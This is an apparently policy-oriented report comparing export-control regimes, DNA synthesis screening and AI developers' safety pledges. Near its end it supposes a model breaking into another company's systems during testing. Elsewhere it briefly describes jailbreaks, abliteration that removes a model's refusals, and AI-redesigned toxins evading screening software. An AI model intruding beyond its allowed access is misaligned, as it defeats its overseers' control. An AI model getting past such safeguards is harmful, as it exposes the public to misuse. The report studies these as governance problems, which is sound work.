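However, these punishments fell on companies, whereas CoCom's members were governments. A September 1987 document held by the Reagan Library (1987) describes the problem as broader than the violations of the firms then under attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Allied governments then investigated and discovered more offences, and Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, concludes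 that few NATO members seem to have been enforcing their laws adequately. CoCom could not penalise a government for weak enforcement. A ministry could punish a member of a developers' club, as MITI punished Toshiba Machine, only if a national law made the breach an offence.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members closed it in 1994 but kept many of the controls until a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced them in 1996. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia and several other countries that CoCom had been set up to restrict. China is not a member. A new member must produce or export arms or sensitive industrial equipment and have effective export controls, and every existing member must agree to admit it.

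Wassenaar's members agree on common lists, as CoCom's did, but they publish them and do not aim them at any named country. The larger difference is that each member decides for itself which exports to license, and no other member can veto them. Members report to each other every six months on deliveries of major weapons to non-members, and tell each other when they refuse to license dual-use goods. If a member approves a sale of the more sensitive goods that is essentially identical to one another member refused in the previous three years, it should tell the others within sixty days. The nuclear suppliers' no-undercut rule requires a member to consult before approving such a sale, whereas Wassenaar's members can learn of it after the goods have left.

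Members still have a veto over joint decisions, because any change to the lists needs consensus. This rule has caused two quite different problems.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights. These tools secretly take over a target's phone or computer, so the members defined intrusion software by what it does. It had to be specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

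The members controlled the systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software. In export control, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The members left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, because otherwise a traveller whose laptop had a virus would have been exporting a controlled item. They also excluded some common tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find errors.

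Security researchers objected that the new category still covered their ordinary work. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a web browser made in California and, to show that the flaw is serious, writes a short program that uses it to get past the browser's protections. That program fits the definition of intrusion software. She may send the program itself to the browser's maker without a licence, but she would arguably need one to email an explanation of how she built it, because the explanation contains technology for developing intrusion software. She would not need a licence to post the same explanation on a public website, because Wassenaar's lists exempt information in the public domain. The rule could therefore delay a private warning to the people able to repair the flaw, but not a public post that attackers could also read.

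The dispute became serious in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the category. The rules would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and the department would generally have refused licences for tools that exploited previously unknown flaws. Google and Facebook were among the companies that objected. A multinational company's security team might have needed licences just to discuss a flaw among colleagues of different nationalities. That September, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest, in which researchers are paid to reveal flaws in phones, because of uncertainty over the controls. The European Union had been applying the 2013 wording since the end of 2014. Part of the American problem was that the Commerce Department had read that wording broadly, although the wording allowed it to.

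The department dropped its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. They made little progress in 2016. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also exempted programs that only install authorised updates, and replaced the broad terms "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control", which better describes how an attacker directs spyware. The United States applied the controls in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed on them, with a broad exception for most legitimate security work.

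The researchers were right about the 2013 text, and the members effectively conceded this by amending it. Attackers and defenders write much the same code, so a definition based on what code does will cover both. The amendments dealt with this by exempting certain purposes. An agreement on AI models that can find software flaws would face the same difficulty and would probably also have to distinguish between users or purposes. It could not simply borrow Wassenaar's wording, because "specially designed" would probably leave out general-purpose models, and the exemption for the public domain would probably cover open-weight ones. The delay is also discouraging, since the members took four years to amend the text, and developers replace their models several times in that period.

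### Matching controls after 2022

The second difficulty was that a hostile member could block new controls. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many Wassenaar members sanctioned it, but it kept its seat and its veto. In 2022 and 2023 other members proposed controls on new technologies, including quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. Russia objected, and the members could agree only on minor and editorial changes.

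Several governments then adopted the controls themselves. Spain restricted quantum computers with more than 34 qubits, the basic units of quantum information, if their error rates were below a set level. The Netherlands restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Britain and Canada introduced similar controls in 2024, and other countries followed over the next year or so. The quantum thresholds were the same from country to country, which suggests that the governments had coordinated. These governments published their control lists, which CoCom's members had kept secret, but they did not publish their reasoning. Britain cited national security risks but would not explain the figures further.

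In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on many of the same items and let exporters send them without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. This gave other governments a reason to match the American controls, because doing so gave their own industries easier access to American technology.

Russia could not block any of this, because nobody needed its consent. But each government wrote its own rules and introduced them at its own pace, so for a time a buyer could turn to a country that had not yet acted. The controls also did not include China, which makes quantum computers itself. In June 2026 the United States went further on its own and began to require licences for some advanced AI models. If one member of a club of AI developers blocked a restriction, the others could similarly each adopt it separately, although the member that had objected would remain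 free to supply what the others withheld.

### The San Francisco Declaration

A smaller group of governments has since begun to define sensitive AI technology outside Wassenaar. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an initiative on technology supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States launched it in December 2025 to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. Four of the ten (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) do not belong to Wassenaar. Russia and China did not sign, so neither can block what the group does next.

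Several important suppliers were also missing at first. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica in June but were not among the first signatories. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. The Netherlands matters most for chips because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

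The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They also include technologies whose misuse could pose significant national security risks. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems and communications networks that the supply chains depend on. Jacob Helberg, the US official who convened the signing, wrote afterwards that defining these foundations together "lets us protect them together", according to The National.

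The signatories affirm that protecting these things is a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, including groups on supply chain cooperation and AI security. The signatories also reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each government still sets its own policy. The declaration does not list controlled items or require anyone to refuse an export or report a refusal, and it has no penalties or procedure for settling disagreements. It does not mention AI models or their weights, although "software" and "knowledge" are broad enough to include them.

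China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed, exclusive groupings in AI. For now, the group has little to exclude anyone from, because its members have no common lists of what to control. If a company in Singapore asked to sell a powerful model to a foreign buyer, the declaration would give Singapore's licensing officials a reason to worry about the sale but no agreed basis for refusing it. The working groups could provide that basis by drawing up common lists, which CoCom's members had from the start.

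## The gene synthesis companies' screening agreement

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five companies founded in 2009, is a closer precedent for an agreement among AI developers than agreements among governments such as the nuclear suppliers' club, CoCom and Wassenaar. The consortium's members compete for the same customers and have agreed to refuse some of those customers' orders.

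Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A researcher enters a sequence of DNA's four chemical letters on a website, and the company builds the molecule and posts it to her. Laboratories use this DNA in ordinary research, such as developing drugs, and nearly all orders are harmless. A few are sensitive because the sequence comes from a dangerous virus or encodes a toxin. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how scientists in New York made poliovirus in 2002 from published sequence data and commercially available DNA, without using any live virus. Making a virus this way also takes laboratory skill, and experts disagree about how much protection that gives.

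### How rivals settled on one protocol

In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of the smallpox virus's genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a London address. Some suppliers already screened their orders, but their methods varied, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* reports that a few refused to screen at all. That summer seven companies formed a forerunner of the IGSC and worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders. They also wanted to lobby for clearer rules before anything went wrong. In 2004 Congress had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and had defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared breaking the law by accident. The group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

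In 2009 the industry split over how strict screening should be. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which human experts would examine any suspicious match. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, then announced a faster and cheaper method, in which software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences and no human would review the results. Critics replied that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew the plan within months. The German group finished its code that November, but Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported that few companies were willing to sign it yet.

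Later that month GeneArt and DNA2.0 founded the IGSC with Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. Their protocol included human review after all and closely resembled the German code. Nobody could have forced the two manufacturers to drop the cheaper method, so they probably did it largely out of fear for their reputation.

### What members check and what they disclose

When a university laboratory orders a gene from a member company, the company collects the customer's name, institution and contact details and checks the name against government lists. Its software compares the sequence with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one public reference database. If the software finds a match of concern, an expert reviews the order and either accepts it, asks for more information about the customer, or refuses it. Members will supply genes from regulated pathogens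 only to what the protocol calls "*bona fide*" laboratories doing legitimate research, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. Members keep screening records for at least eight years.

The consortium publishes this protocol but provides its pathogen database to members. Individual companies disclose much less about their own screening. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 organisations in late 2023 for *Screening State of Play* (2024), and only two consortium members were willing to share their procedures in full. The few companies that publish everything argue that good screening should work even against someone who knows how it operates, but most companies prefer not to risk it.

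Unlike the nuclear exporters of the mid-1970s, gene synthesis companies can all read their agreement's rules, but an attacker learns little about how each company applies them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) include among their goals for 2030 that a bad actor should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. The drawback is that honest customers and the other members may not be able to tell either.

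### Joining and staying in

Gene synthesis companies can become voting members, and smaller companies, non-profit bodies and universities can become associates, according to IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*. Applicants must show that they can screen by running a set of test sequences. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) counted 23 members and noted that the consortium does not require members to repeat the test.

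If a member later screened orders less carefully than it had agreed to, the others would have no routine way of finding out. The consortium could presumably expel it, and it would then lose access to the database and some of its reputation. It would rarely face legal penalties as well. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* found in 2024 that no country legally required companies to screen their orders, although selling certain sequences to an unauthorised buyer could still be an offence. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the members have agreed how responsible companies should behave and "asked one another to comply".

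Members can also warn each other about suspicious orders through an internal channel. These warnings resemble the nuclear suppliers' denial notices, but no member has to use the channel, and only one of the members Kane and Parker interviewed mentioned it unprompted. A company that receives an order may not know that a competitor has just refused it.

### Outsiders and the cost of screening

The five founders estimated in 2009 that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009), and a release from the IGSC (2018) repeated the figure. More recent descriptions, such as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), refer only to a majority. Even if accurate, the figure would be weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous buyer needs only one willing supplier. ChinaTalk's *How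 the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers in China and warns that customers could order from whichever country is most permissive.

Outsiders also save money. Gammack writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a supplier that skips it may win the order. Most of the established members Kane and Parker interviewed noticed the cost, although three said it was not very high. Many considered it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. All but six of the members also screened shorter sequences than the protocol then required, which is more work because short sequences produce more false alarms. Kane and Parker caution that the companies that agreed to talk were probably the most responsible ones. They approached 56 organisations, and 38 did not take part.

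The members can afford this self-restraint partly because they refuse few orders. A developer that withheld a model from general release would turn away nearly all the model's potential customers, including the harmless ones. Checking each customer and request, as the gene companies do, would cost the developer far less.

### Whether suppliers refuse dangerous orders

In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers. They ordered DNA that did not exactly match any regulated pathogen but that a skilled laboratory could use to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Epstein and colleagues report that 36 of the 38 were willing to supply the DNA. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium.

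The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This defence is partly reasonable, since the protocol lets members sell sensitive DNA to legitimate researchers. A supplier that sold to a well-known laboratory may have missed the sequence, or may have noticed it and trusted the buyer, so the result is weak evidence that any particular member broke the protocol. Still, almost every supplier accepted the orders, whether or not it was a member, which is worrying because it suggests that membership made little difference to this kind of order.

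A common test would help settle such disputes. An IGSC working group tried to design one, and *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that accuracy is hard to assess because definitions of risk are ambiguous. Two companies can disagree in good faith about whether a sequence is dangerous, particularly if it comes from an organism that no government regulates. The working group became a separate body in 2024, but by June 2026 it had issued no test sets or standards. Only seven of the suppliers Kane and Parker interviewed evaluated their own screening regularly or at random.

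### The 2025 findings and controlled access

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a Microsoft-led test of whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this software. The researchers used such tools to redesign toxic proteins on a computer, aiming to change the sequence while keeping the structure, and then ran the results through existing screening software. Thousands of the redesigned versions passed undetected, though they may not have worked as toxins, because keeping a protein's structure does not guarantee that it keeps its function.

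The team included people from two competing DNA suppliers, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, and from organisations that make screening tools. Together they wrote an update that missed only about 3% of the dangerous sequences in a second test. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the fixes went to DNA synthesis companies around the world. Competitors had a strong reason to cooperate because they all had the same weakness and none lost a sale by fixing it.

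The researchers then had to decide what to publish. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the work, but the same material could help someone evade screening. The paper in *Science* describes the methods and results, while a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive material. Scientists who want access tell IBBIS their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews the request. If it approves, they sign an agreement covering use and confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so scientists can receive the less sensitive parts without the rest. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to relax the restrictions later, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

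This is restricted release applied to research data. It works because one body holds the material and has no commercial interest in handing it out. However, if an approved user breaks the agreement, IBBIS cannot retrieve their copy, just as a developer cannot recall a model's released weights.

### Why governments tolerated the agreement

Competitors that agree to turn customers away normally risk an antitrust challenge, but no authority is known to have brought one against the IGSC. One likely reason is that the US government also wanted companies to screen orders and customers. Eight days after the consortium announced its protocol, the US health department published draft guidance recommending similar checks. The IGSC found the draft largely consistent with its own rules, and the department issued the final version in 2010.

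The protocol also interferes little with ordinary competition. Members agree on how to check an order, but each decides for itself whether to sell, and a legitimate laboratory can still buy sensitive DNA if it proves its purpose. The companies do not agree on prices or pool their customer lists. In 2010 the health department rejected a proposal for a common list of approved customers, partly because suppliers would have had to share their own customer lists. An agreement to withhold a whole AI model would restrict much more legitimate trade, so its members could not count on the same tolerance.

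### From guidance to purchasing conditions

The 2010 guidance was voluntary. A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers followed it anyway. It also noted that the government could create a stronger incentive through its research funding, because federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers. The government adopted this idea in 2024. Under the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its screening rules, although suppliers only had to declare that they did. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within months.

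The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 or more letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test the suppliers themselves, which the consortium does not do after they join. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose her funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and her violation can count against her whole institution. The government is enforcing screening largely through the customers, who have more to lose than they would save by using a cheaper supplier.

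The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's part in it depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new machines.

Privately funded buyers are also exempt, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills before Congress would cover the whole American market. After seventeen years of voluntary screening, major American suppliers support such legislation, partly because it would bind competitors that now save money by not screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

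Britain published guidance similar to America's in October 2024. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that the British, American, international and IGSC standards now agree on the main customer checks, including verifying every customer's identity. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would go further by legally requiring suppliers to screen orders and check customers who place sensitive ones, but legislators were still considering it in mid-2026. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. This is plausible for a company that sells to American universities, but a supplier with only local customers would lose nothing by ignoring the rules.

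## What AI developers have agreed through pledges and industry bodies

AI developers have signed several joint pledges since 2022, but nearly all concern how to test, secure and report on models. Only the Seoul commitments of 2024 require companies to withhold a model that is too dangerous, and each company decides for itself when its models reach that point. Gene synthesis companies, by contrast, agreed on a common way to decide which orders to refuse.

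### The White House commitments and how companies kept them

In June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint best practices for deploying language models. They recommended, for instance, that developers ban harmful uses and enforce the ban by filtering content, limiting how many requests customers can send, and approving customers' applications before launch. These measures make it safer to offer a model to the public, but the companies did not agree to withhold any models, and they set up no way to check each other's compliance.

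The first large pledge came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities before major public releases, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limitations. The commitments contain no rule for what a company should do if a test finds something alarming. The promise about weights covered only unreleased ones, so Meta could sign it and continue publishing the weights of its models.

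At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so they didn't cover a company's new model if it only matched the leading ones. In September the White House changed them to apply to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Only the commitment on reporting required companies to publish anything, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor the rest. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check compliance from outside by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company restricts access to model weights to staff who need it. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question and agreed on 76% of the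 480 scores. The whole team settled the others.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The second group had only two months less to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, those companies had partly pledged to do what they were already doing. For example, every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps market the models.

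Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which is listed in the text among eleven companies that scored zero but has full marks in the table. By either figure, most companies published nothing that satisfied the researchers.

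A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, because a description of its defences could help a thief. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. Other scores are probably too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated media, and Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies broke the promise, though it is good evidence that outsiders cannot verify it.

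Even so, it is a poor basis for an agreement on sensitive models, because withholding a model fails if someone steals its weights. The study also could not measure whether companies held models back, since none of the eight commitments required them to and none of the 30 questions covered it.

### The Seoul commitments and self-set thresholds

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China.

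Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that four more companies had joined by December 2025 but that only twelve companies had published a policy, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish one. Of the twelve policies, METR counts nine with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development.

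The companies' thresholds differ. G42 considers whether a model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningfully more help with known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Meta considers how far the most advanced models would "uniquely enable" an attack.

Suppose developer A has released a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and developer B then finishes an equally helpful one. B's model is clearly dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, but it adds almost nothing to what a novice can already get, which now includes A's model. Under the second comparison, developers could use one reckless release to justify every later one. OpenAI's wording rules this out, while Meta's leaves it unclear whether a rival's model counts. The nuclear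 suppliers also let each member decide what "restraint" meant, but they at least shared a list of the goods it applied to.

### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

A company can also rewrite its policy without asking the other signatories, whereas the nuclear suppliers' guidelines of 1978 could change only by unanimous consent. METR's December 2025 review listed Anthropic among the companies that had promised to halt development if their safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI added a related exception to its policy in April 2025, which let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

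The argument for the change is reasonable. If A pauses while B is equally far ahead, B will probably release a similar model within months, and A will have lost customers and influence without keeping the capability from anyone. But the condition fails when A and B are level with each other. Neither has a lead, so both continue, even if each would gladly stop if the other did. A promise to pause if named competitors also pause would avoid this problem. A company can offer that promise alone, but it has no effect until the competitors accept, which takes an agreement.

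### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' closest equivalent to a standing supplier club is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies also scored highest on the White House commitments, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. The forum's technical reports, which are partly meant to help companies comply, may have contributed to the higher scores. But its members are also large developers with many models to report on, so membership may have made little difference.

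In 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The second is information about threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

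Members have more reason to warn each other about jailbreaks than about dangerous capabilities. If one member discovers a jailbreak that probably works on everyone's models, it can warn the others so they can repair theirs. It loses almost nothing by doing so, much as the competing DNA suppliers lost nothing by fixing a weakness in the screening software they all used. But if it discovers that its unreleased model can break into company networks unaided, it can't warn the others without revealing how advanced its model is. Because sharing is voluntary, it may prefer to keep quiet about the capability its rivals most need to know about.

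The announcement describes the agreement as narrow, covering only serious risks to national security and public safety and restricting the information to member companies. The forum worked with the members' lawyers for a year to define the scope and establish legal protections. The announcement does not list what members may not share, but prices, customer lists and launch dates fit none of the three categories, so the protections presumably would not cover a member that shared them.

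The forum says that early on it helped Anthropic notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks, and helped OpenAI share with them its reports on people misusing its models. Both companies also published this material. Outsiders cannot tell how much members have shared since, because the forum keeps the information among its members.

None of this restricts what members may release. If one member warns that models of a certain size can now plan cyberattacks, another may still release such a model. The agreement also differs from the nuclear suppliers' denial notices, in which a supplier informs other members that it has refused a particular buyer. An AI developer could use the "threats" category to warn other members about a hacker who tried to steal its weights. It is less clear that it could report a customer it turned away because his plans for the model seemed suspicious.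 The members do have an established channel and some experience of using it, and they could extend it to refusals or planned releases if their lawyers agreed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies are among the forum's six members.

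The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and attempts to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

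Suppose A's new model breaks into another company's systems during a test. A's monitoring should detect the intrusion, its internal team should find out why the controls failed, and the auditor should report the failure to the board committee. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to accidents like OpenAI's at Hugging Face. But the auditor has no power under the accord to stop A from releasing the model, and A does not have to show the auditor's findings to B or the public, so B could not tell whether A was keeping its side of the agreement.

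Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says it is not legally binding and has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they should test. AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the leading companies already had such controls, and that the accord mainly helps them because smaller competitors would struggle to afford the same controls if Congress made them compulsory. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law.

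Officials met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI, and CNA (2026) lists the dates they set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have had a board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring an auditor suggests that the companies did not already have all of this in place.

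Outsiders will be able to check whether each company makes its announcement on time, although they may learn little about the quality of the audits. The companies also promised to meet to develop safety standards and best practices. They could discuss common limits on release there, but the accord does not require it.

### The Paris call

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The call was open to further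 signatures, which could explain the extra governments in the Dutch list but not the absence of Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate". They also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This commitment to publish goes further than the White House Accord, under which the auditors report to a board. If the signatories keep it, a developer could compare a rival's test results with its own, as an agreement based on a common capability threshold would require.

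The call sets no such threshold. Stanciuc notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit writes that it is "not yet clear" how anyone will enforce the commitments. The text does mention safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, so a government that signed could use its own law if it has a relevant one.

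The wording on open-weight models is especially cautious. The developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, including through abliteration, a technique that alters the weights so the model stops refusing requests. They add that anyone addressing this risk should preserve the benefits of open-weight development. The shutdown promise does not extend to downloaded copies. Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face all depend on open weights to some extent, so some of the companies that signed would probably have rejected a stronger text.

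The call also covers warnings about serious incidents, including warnings between AI companies. The signatories promised only to recognise the value of better incident reporting and to explore whether a new mechanism would help. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to share such information, but Mistral AI, Cohere and most of the other companies that signed in Paris were not among its six members in 2024.

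### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the forum's founders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been planning a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that the three companies had held several working-group meetings since July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cooperation on 15 September. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower AI development.

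The model for an AI industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has advantages that a voluntary AI body would lack. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so they cannot avoid its rules by staying out. FINRA can also fine members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

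The three companies originally wanted federal oversight too. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argued that the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without the government's support.

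The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources, reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it would support outside testing before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify independent auditors, which the White House Accord requires without saying who qualifies, and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, most of which are too vague for an outsider to check.

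The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the group thought the center lacked the resources to cover the most advanced models. The group also had not decided who could join. The authority would define which models count as frontier models and so need evaluation. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round, although their later models could qualify.

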